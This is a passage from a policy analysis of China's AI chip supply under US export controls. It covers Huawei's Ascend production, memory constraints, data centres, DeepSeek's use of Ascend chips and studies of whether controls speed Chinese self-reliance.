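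The second difficulty is yield, the share of chips that work. A single defect can ruin a die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, so large dies fail more often than small ones. If defects fall at random, then:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives an example in which a factory gets a 70 per cent yield on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, the yield would be about 18 per cent on a die of 665 square millimetres, the size of each of the two dies in a 910C, and 35 per cent on one of 400 square millimetres, the size of each of the two in a 950. Huawei probably made its new chip smaller for this reason, giving up computing power on each chip to get more working chips from each wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory prints them.

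SMIC doesn't publish its yields. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's AI chips had reached nearly 40 per cent, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier. If that is right, SMIC's yield on large dies was higher than Epoch AI's example implies, but it still had to throw away more than half of them.

### High-bandwidth memory

Memory limited Huawei's output in 2026 more than SMIC did. Almost all of the high-bandwidth memory in Chinese AI chips had come from South Korea. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, before the US ban on selling it to China took effect. Epoch AI estimated how much of this Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

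1. Huawei received an assumed 80 per cent of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 of its older 910B chips, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight stacks each. Those chips contain 6.08 million stacks. About a fifth of chips fail when a factory packages the memory with the processors, so Huawei would have used 7.6 million.
3. The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which about 280,000 would work.

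Epoch AI added another 150,000 chips to its estimate because smuggled memory had probably let Huawei save some of its stockpile in 2025. Epoch AI calls this addition "highly speculative". It assumes that unusually high sales at two distributors of Samsung chips came from smuggling.

Chinese manufacturers are starting to make the memory themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the leader, CXMT, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for it at the end of 2025 and would reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI calculated that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, could supply enough memory for about 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in 2026.

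That may be too optimistic. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume at the end of November. Huawei sells chips with its own brand of the memory but does not name the manufacturer. If Downing is right and the 240,000 chips are not produced, Huawei's output for the year would be about 14 per cent lower than Epoch AI estimated.

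Huawei has also found a way to use less of the scarce high-bandwidth memory, by designing separate chips for the two stages of answering a prompt. In the first stage, a model processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, it generates the answer a piece at a time and needs fast memory because it fetches its weights again for each piece. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage and probably gave it a slower, cheaper kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large amounts. It reserves high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which handles the second stage.

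### Chipmaking tools

China's chip factories still rely heavily on foreign machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese companies to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei's answer is to stack one layer of processor on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers from SMIC could hold nearly as many transistors over the same area as one layer from a much better factory.

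Bonding machines, which join two layers, are easier to get than lithography machines. Most come from European and Japanese companies. US controls do not cover them, but do cover the machines that fill the tiny vertical connections with metal, which matter more when a chip has three or more layers. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026.

Stacking makes the yield problem worse because both layers have to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the two-layer phone chips would work (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), but only 1 to 2 per cent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei is therefore starting with phone chips. It does not plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack layers made with a far more advanced process.

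### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimated that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei also expected to make 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch AI calculated its total by adding up the number of chips that each source of memory could support. The last column shows those numbers multiplied by the computing power of each chip.

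| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled, mostly Korean | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

These add up to about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. About two-fifths of that computing power depends on foreign memory that Huawei has stockpiled or obtained in breach of US rules, and the stockpile should run out in 2026.

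Nvidia was on course to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips but less than 4 per cent by computing power, or 6 per cent at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei.

On Epoch AI's figures, making a hundred times as many chips would take Huawei to almost four times Nvidia's 2026 output. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a wider gap, writing that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even with that increase. Its claim holds only for chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, where Epoch AI puts the gap at nearly 200 times.

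If Huawei has 80 per cent of Chinese production, Chinese designers together would make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting about the same amount of computing power abroad, which gives a rough idea of how much they could lose under the November rule.

### The domestic share of the Chinese market

Chinese chips look much stronger by market share. The research firm IDC estimated that Chinese makers supplied roughly two-fifths of the AI processors shipped in China in 2025, and Nvidia a little over half. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. He was trying to persuade Washington to relax the controls, and Nvidia has since sold H200s in China.

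In June 2026 Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate China's AI server market as Nvidia retreated, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware made an even more confident forecast, that Chinese accelerators would supply 90% of the domestic market (*China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

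Chinese chipmakers can hold a large share of the home market even when the country is severely short of chips. If imports stopped and they made as many chips as before, their share would rise to 100 per cent, but the country would get less new computing power. Market figures also leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### The Horinger data centre

Huawei has put many of its chips into a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing power from satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, since almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips and could supply 286 megawatts of power to their computers.

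Cottier and Bye then inferred which chips each building probably held from what Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. They estimated that the three buildings already running held about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Together these amount to 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. It also has more than all the Ascend chips that Huawei was due to make in 2026 combined.

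Cottier and Bye looked at other large Chinese sites and found only two, one of them in Ulanqab, that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The cluster that ByteDance planned to rent in Malaysia would also be slightly larger than Horinger, at about 90,000 H100e. One rental contract could thus give a Chinese company as much computing power as one of the biggest data centres in China, along with Nvidia's software.

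### Software

Almost every AI developer has used Nvidia's software, CUDA, for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. In a separate article, Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and expected Chinese developers to keep training models on Western chips whenever they could get them.

Software can matter as much as the chip. Epoch AI cites measurements by SemiAnalysis in which the same Nvidia machine produced 1,920 tokens (short pieces of text) a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. US controls do not stop Chinese companies from writing better software, and Huawei has published much of its CANN software so that others can improve it. In September 2026 DeepSeek announced that it had worked with Huawei on programming tools for Ascend chips, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with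 Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

### Running models on Ascend chips

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei chips. The Ascend 950 was already handling a substantial amount of its live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Live use is better evidence than a laboratory test because paying customers notice slow service. DeepSeek described the speed and cost as among the best in the world, according to 叶's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026).

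DeepSeek's own figures, reproduced in HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026), are more modest. DeepSeek compared each Ascend chip with one from a rival it did not name.

| Per chip | Ascend | Unnamed rival | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens read per second | 26,030 | 77,740 | 3.0 times |
| Tokens written per second | 7,409 | 17,840 | 2.4 times |
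| Revenue per hour at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 2.7 times |

The rival chip may well be one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, since DeepSeek's software also supports those. If so, Huawei's chip performs much better in practice than its peak arithmetic speed suggests, because the Blackwell B300 is five to seven times faster on that measure. Generating answers depends largely on memory bandwidth, where Huawei is less far behind. If the rival is an older Nvidia chip, the result is less impressive.

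The workload was also favourable. Prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed 97.2 per cent of that text and could reuse the stored results. The chips had to process only about 2,700 new tokens per prompt on average. The figures cover two hours of service.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in November that Huawei was about two years behind Nvidia, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Epoch AI estimates the gap in peak performance per chip at about four years. Both estimates could be right, because Liang's engineers use whole systems with their own software, and Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting very large numbers of them.

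Huawei is also renting out these chips abroad despite the shortage at home. On 1 December TechNode reported that Huawei's cloud business was taking an Ascend 950 computing service to overseas markets.

### Training models on Ascend chips

Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. Epoch AI reports that they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

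Huawei made some progress in AI training in 2026. In April it said that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, a smaller version of DeepSeek's V4, Baptista reported for Reuters. Neither company has said how large a part. A team led by Huawei later used at least 1,000 910Cs for post-training on DeepSeek's largest model, according to Tom's Hardware. Post-training adjusts an existing model and usually takes far less computing than the original training. A thousand 910Cs have about the computing power of 760 H100s, so the project was roughly the size at which the November rule begins to require a licence.

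In June, Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at running models but were still struggling with training, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The South China Morning Post likewise reported that the most advanced Chinese models still depended on American chips for training.

The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats whether this is technically plausible as an open question. If the claim is true, it is the best evidence so far that a Chinese company can train a large model entirely without Nvidia's chips.

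Progress in running models on Chinese chips can indirectly help with training. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told 科技日报 (*DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速*, 2026) that moving this work to Chinese chips would free some of the most powerful chips for developing new models. For example, a company with 10,000 H100s and enough Ascends to serve its customers can use all the H100s for training.

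### Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia

Chinese officials have restricted Nvidia's sales as well. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied building in any way to control the chip remotely. The Financial Times reported that in September the regulator told large internet companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

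In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had required new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed. The Financial Times found that some local governments also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. The subsidy helps to offset the cost of running these chips, which generally use more electricity for the same work.

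Beijing has been less consistent about the H200. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had told shipping agents not to bring the chip into China. Two weeks later Reuters reported that the government had approved a first batch for some of the largest internet companies.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei was due to make in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By keeping most of the chips out, Beijing leaves its AI companies short of computing power and with little choice but to buy from Huawei and its Chinese rivals, or to look for Nvidia chips abroad.

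## Whether tighter controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

China is becoming more self-reliant in AI chips, but it is harder to tell whether tighter American controls are speeding this up.

Before the November 2026 rule, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's chips, would expand its capacity for advanced chips from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC reaches 80,000 in 2027, it will only have matched that forecast, though some people will probably credit the rule. If it reaches 90,000, the rule might explain some of the extra 10,000. Nobody can observe what SMIC would have done without the rule, so any estimate of the rule's effect depends on a comparison with something else, such as an earlier forecast.

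"Speeding up self-reliance" can also mean that Beijing wants self-reliance more, that Chinese chipmakers get more money and customers, or that factories make more or better chips. These do not always happen together. The New York Times wrote only about Beijing's sense of urgency, which was already so strong that the rule could add little to it.

### How lost supply could help Chinese chipmakers

Suppose a company in Shenzhen loses the 1,000 H100s it was renting in Johor and buys Huawei's Ascend chips instead. Huawei can spend the revenue on engineers and new designs. SMIC gets more practice making the chips, and chipmakers improve largely by finding out why chips fail. If the reports about Huawei's yield are right, SMIC nearly doubled in a year the number of working AI chips it gets from each wafer. The Shenzhen company's programmers also learn Huawei's software, so it is more likely to buy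 Ascends again.

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that something similar is happening across the industry. It describes how public investment, government purchasing rules and fear of losing supplies have led Chinese buyers to replace foreign chips and tools. On this account, the controls limit China's access to the best technology in the short term but make its push for independence more united and ambitious.

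Jensen Huang made the best-known version of the argument as head of Nvidia. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that the controls had failed, because they had given Chinese companies the drive and government support to develop their own chips faster. He wanted Chinese developers to keep building on American technology, since developers who know Nvidia's software tend to go on buying Nvidia's chips. He also argued that sales in China help pay for the research that keeps Nvidia ahead.

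Huang had a commercial interest in making this argument, and the evidence for its claim about lost revenue is mixed. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) uses an economic model to estimate that American firms would lose about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year after a complete break with China. Firms in mainland China would gain only about $9 billion of that, less than South Korean, European, Taiwanese or Japanese firms. The Chinese share would probably be larger for AI chips, because American rules also cover most of the chips that those other suppliers could offer. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes a study that found no impact on innovation from the recent controls, which weakens the claim that lost sales in China are already holding American chipmakers back.

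Huang's argument about software is stronger, because when DeepSeek publishes good programming tools for Ascend chips, every other Chinese company can use them. Those tools would still be available if Washington later relaxed the controls.

### Why more orders may not mean more chips

China set up its state chip fund years before the first AI chip controls. The fund's second round, in 2019, was already about 47 per cent larger than its first, and its third, in 2024, was about 69 per cent larger than its second. The 2024 increase looks like a response to the controls, but some of it would probably have happened anyway.

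Sales figures have the same problem. In December 2025 TrendForce projected that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60 per cent in 2026 and that domestic suppliers would take about half of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The forecast came eleven months before the rule, so growth of that size in 2026 would not show that the rule had an effect, though earlier controls may have contributed to the growth.

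Extra demand also does little to raise output when factories are already selling everything they can make. Huawei has more orders than it can fill, so if another large customer orders Ascends for 2027, others may get fewer. Prices could rise, and higher profits would help pay for new factories, but those take years to build.

Money may not be the main obstacle. The supply of memory limits Huawei's production more than SMIC's manufacturing does. Chinese memory makers were having a record year in 2026 before the rule came out, but they lack experience with high-bandwidth memory and access to some of the best machines. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

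Demand could matter more later. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei could then fill many more orders, and the weakness of each chip would become a bigger problem than the memory shortage. Customers who switch to Huawei in 2027 might therefore affect its output more in 2029 than in 2027.

Beijing can also create demand for Chinese chips on its own, as it has by keeping most of Nvidia's H200s out. This weakens Huang's argument, because selling to China keeps Chinese companies dependent only if Beijing lets them buy. His supporters could reply that Beijing came to distrust American suppliers because of the earlier controls, particularly those on Huawei. If they are right, the controls sped up self-reliance, but relaxing them now would not reverse the effect.

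### Controls on chips and controls on tools

Measured by the number of chips China can make in the next few years, controls on chips broadly help Chinese chipmakers and controls on tools hurt them. But controls on tools and memory can also help the Chinese companies that make those products. A ban on foreign memory, for example, hurts Huawei but helps CXMT, China's leading maker of high-bandwidth memory, because it leaves Huawei with almost no other supplier.

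| What the United States restricts | Who gains orders in China | Early effect on Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, bought or rented | Chip designers such as Huawei | Small, if factories are already full |
| Foreign factories that make Chinese designs | SMIC | Lower |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT | Lower |
| Chipmaking machines | Toolmakers such as Naura | Lower |

Huawei's move to SMIC shows how a control can increase self-reliance while making the product worse. Huawei almost certainly would have stayed with TSMC if the United States had let it, so the ban gave SMIC its most important AI customer. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is also working with SMIC on manufacturing processes and building its own factories, not all of which are under export controls. But Huawei's newest Ascend chip has only about half the computing power of an H100.

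The two kinds of control also affect each other. Blocking chips but letting China buy every chipmaking machine would be the policy most likely to speed up self-reliance, because Chinese factories would have guaranteed customers and the means to expand. Selling chips while blocking machines would have the opposite effect, and it resembles what the United States tried with the H200. Since 2022 the United States has mostly restricted both, so Chinese chipmakers have had plenty of customers but trouble supplying them.

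The November rule also does both, because it restricts renting and makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that shares in four Chinese designers of AI chips fell after the announcement. On 25 November, three of them, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX, reached their lowest prices since listing, before recovering slightly.

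The fall in these companies' shares suggests that investors worried more about who would make the chips than they hoped the rule would bring new customers, although share prices move for many reasons. Biren said it had already switched to Chinese manufacturers and packaging companies. An industry analyst told Yicai Global that even with enough orders, designers might have to reconsider when they could get factory capacity and how much. The analyst also thought that foreign restrictions could speed up China's advanced manufacturing and help its factories and toolmakers.

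### What happened to firms under earlier controls

Economic studies of how Chinese companies reacted to earlier US controls give some support to the claim that tighter controls speed up self-reliance. None of the main studies measures how many AI chips China makes.

#### The 2007 China rule

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

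The study used difference-in-differences, a method that measures how the gap between the two groups changed. If patent applications rose from 10 to 16 at affected firms and from 10 to 12 at comparison firms, the estimated effect of the rule would be four applications. Subtracting the comparison firms' increase removes changes that affect both groups, such as general growth in Chinese patenting.

| Outcome at affected firms | Change attributed to the rule |
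|---|---|
| Value of controlled goods imported from the United States | −89.5% |
| Value of controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications in controlled technologies | +65.1% |
| Sales | −3.4% |

Affected firms thus did more research while selling slightly less. Privately owned firms accounted for most of the increase in innovation.

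Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also filed more patent applications in those technologies. The number started close to zero, so the 361 per cent increase amounts to about one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule, so some may have become suppliers because of the rule.

The comparison is good but not perfect, because BIS considered products' military use, how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold them when deciding which to drop, rather than choosing at random. Liu and colleagues also matched each affected firm with a similar comparison firm. The increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. To check that firms were not just filing copies of foreign inventions, they also looked at patents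 that the authorities later granted, and found an increase there too.

A comparison between firms can miss effects on the whole country. If affected firms hired engineers away from comparison firms, the gap between them would grow even though China had no more engineers than before. If Beijing responded by subsidising research at both groups, the comparison would miss the resulting increase in research.

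#### Firms on US blacklists

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined what happened when BIS put Chinese firms on the Entity List and two similar lists. It compared these firms and their American suppliers with similar firms that the controls had not affected.

The Chinese firms ended more relationships with American suppliers and formed new ones with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, which suggests that they replaced many of the suppliers they had lost. Revenue also rose at non-American companies that already supplied them. Crosignani and colleagues cite the Dutch company ASML, which sold more chipmaking machines to Chinese firms until the Netherlands restricted those sales.

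This is fairly strong evidence that controls cause firms to switch suppliers, because the two groups had not been diverging beforehand. It does not show that the new suppliers' products were as good, since a firm that replaces an American memory supplier with a Chinese one counts as having switched even if its own products become slower. The data also come partly from public filings and press releases, and a blacklisted company has good reason to stop advertising its American suppliers.

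Share prices of affected American suppliers fell about 2.5 per cent more than expected after an announcement, an average loss of $857 million per company and about $130 billion in total. The suppliers did not find enough new customers elsewhere in the following three years.

American suppliers also became more cautious than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and formed far fewer new ones. Data-centre operators may react similarly to the November rule. An operator that doesn't want to calculate TPP or investigate owners could turn away a Chinese customer that needs only 200 H100s. The refusal, rather than the rule itself, would then give that customer a reason to buy Chinese chips.

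#### Disagreement in other research

*US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes a study of controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019. The study found that the controls led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations", which fits the results for the 2007 rule.

Research on the Entity List is less consistent. Some economists have found that Chinese firms filed fewer and less valuable patents after BIS listed them, while others have found that the firms filed more. Both effects are plausible. A listed firm can lose tools and foreign partners its research depends on, while its Chinese suppliers gain a customer they would otherwise have had to compete for.

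This evidence may not fully apply to AI chips. After 2007, Chinese firms could still import many of the controlled goods, from the United States or elsewhere, while they worked on replacements. The present rules cover nearly all advanced AI chips, whichever country makes them, and other controls restrict the machines needed to copy them. Chinese firms are probably under more pressure to innovate than they were in 2007, but their task is certainly harder.

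### How much production would replace the rented chips

For the November rule, a rough calculation shows how much work Chinese factories would have to do. Dividing the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad by China's yearly output gives the number of years of production needed to replace it. Using ChinaTalk's central estimate of rented computing and output of about 1.1 million H100e in 2026:

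1,030,000 ÷ 1,100,000 = 0.94 years

That is about 11 months. The table shows how this figure changes with other estimates of rented computing and narrower measures of output. The last column counts only Huawei chips that do not need stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

| Rented computing | All Chinese designers (1.1 million H100e a year) | Huawei (880,000) | Huawei without foreign memory (500,000) |
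|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 H100e (ChinaTalk, low) | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 670,000 H100e (King, minimum) | 0.6 years | 0.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 1.03 million H100e (ChinaTalk, central) | 0.9 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.8 million H100e (ChinaTalk, high) | 1.6 years | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 9 million H100e (King, maximum) | 8.2 years | 10.2 years | 18 years |

The bottom row is very unlikely, even in King's view. ChinaTalk offers some support for its central estimate. One analyst added up China's supply of computing power, including rented chips, and another estimated how much its AI companies were using. They compared results only after both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk admits that both could still be wrong by similar amounts.

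Other customers already want all the chips in those eleven months of output. To replace the rented computing over two years without taking chips from anyone else, Chinese designers would have to produce an extra 515,000 H100e a year, 47 per cent more than they made in 2026, and do so after Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory has run out.

The H100e unit also overstates the performance of Chinese chips. On paper, Huawei's 910C has 76 per cent of an H100's computing power, but DeepSeek researchers concluded that it performs only 60 per cent as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. If other Chinese chips fall short of their specifications by the same proportion, the central estimate rises from 11 months to about 14.

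Computing power for training would be the hardest to replace. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips have slow memory, which makes them poorly suited to training. The 2026 output of 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory is about 120,000 H100e. At that rate, replacing 1.03 million H100e would take more than eight years, although production of this memory is growing quickly.

These figures assume that Chinese companies lose all the computing they rent abroad, which they won't. ChinaTalk's estimate includes data centres in the United States, which the rule does not cover, and some overseas use will be exempt, licensed or below the threshold. If Chinese companies keep half of the rented computing, Chinese designers could replace the rest with less than six months of their 2026 output.

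### What Chinese companies could do instead

Buying Chinese chips is only one response to the rule, and several others would do nothing for Chinese factories.

The quickest large replacement for rented computing may be the 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. If Beijing let them in, their computing power would equal 58 per cent of ChinaTalk's central estimate of the amount rented. According to King, licences limit each customer to 75,000 H200s, but that many would still provide about five-sixths of the computing power ByteDance planned to rent in Malaysia. If Beijing admits the chips because of the November rule, the rule will have made China more dependent on Nvidia in the short term.

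Smugglers could replace some of the rest. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, most of it probably in 2024 and 2025. At roughly 330,000 a year, smugglers would need about three years to replace everything Chinese companies rent. The new country licences should make smuggling harder.

Companies can also keep renting. They could apply for licences, move to data centres in the United States, use the exemption for recommender systems or divide their work among unconnected operators. Dividing the work suits running models better than training them.

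That may explain SemiAnalysis's prediction, reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), that Chinese companies will train models in China and run them overseas. Until now, they have had good reason to train overseas and run models in China. If they switch, Chinese chipmakers would gain demand for training chips, which they are worst at supplying, and could lose some demand for chips that run models, which they supply fairly well. SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, but this does not mean the customers have ordered Huawei chips instead.

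Some companies will make do with fewer chips. A developer with 10,000 chips that loses 4,000 can train the same model in two-thirds more time, train a smaller one, or find a method that needs 40 per cent less computing. More efficient methods would reduce China's need for foreign chips even if it produced no more of its own. They could also make weaker Chinese chips good enough for more customers, which would help Huawei indirectly.

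Chinese developers have been coping with shortages of computing power for some time. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to several leading companies, concluded that these shortages were holding Chinese AI back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry.

### A lead now and dependence later

Speeding up Chinese self-reliance would mean the controls had failed if their aim is to keep China dependent on American chips for as long as possible. It could be an acceptable drawback, though, if the aim is to keep Chinese models behind American ones during the next few years.

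In a hypothetical case without controls, China would match American AI in 2028 and stop needing foreign chips in 2036. Controls would change those dates to 2031 and 2034, respectively. They would extend the American lead by three years but end the United States' ability to threaten a chip cutoff two years sooner. That trade-off would be good if the most important advances in AI come before 2031, but poor if the United States is likely to need the threat in 2035.

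The loss looks fairly distant on current forecasts. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. China could stop buying foreign chips before then and still have much less computing power than the United States. Self-reliance would therefore not by itself end the American lead, but Washington could no longer widen that lead by restricting supplies.

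CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* makes a related case in reply to Marco Macchiavelli, one of the economists behind the New York Fed study. It accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. It says the worst outcome would be for other countries' companies to supply what American ones cannot, helping China catch up and then sell its own products around the world. This is a good argument for getting the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to apply similar controls, but a weaker defence of restrictions that China can escape mainly by building its own industry.

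China's dependence on American chips also gives Washington limited leverage, because it can't take back chips that China has already bought. The Institute for Progress (IFP) found that AI developers have kept using older generations of chips to train leading models for roughly four years. If the United States sold China a million H200s and then stopped, Chinese companies could use them for years while Huawei expanded. Cutting off supplies also persuades buyers to find another supplier, so the threat loses much of its value once Washington has carried it out.

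Renting chips to Chinese companies gave the United States more leverage than selling them, because a renter has no chips to keep if access is cut off. A Chinese company that trains its models in Johor also has less reason to help improve Huawei's software. By restricting these rentals, BIS may be giving up the form of Chinese dependence that the United States could most easily use.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, at least eleven Chinese organisations with links to the state have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Cutting off such an organisation's access does little good once it has trained its model.

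Case-by-case licensing would let officials keep some of this leverage. They could let a Chinese retailer go on renting 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, require the data centre operator to report what the retailer uses them for, and refuse a company with military links. The retailer would have less reason to switch to Huawei, but China would have some extra computing power. If officials refuse nearly everyone, they will preserve more of the US lead but send more customers to Chinese chipmakers.
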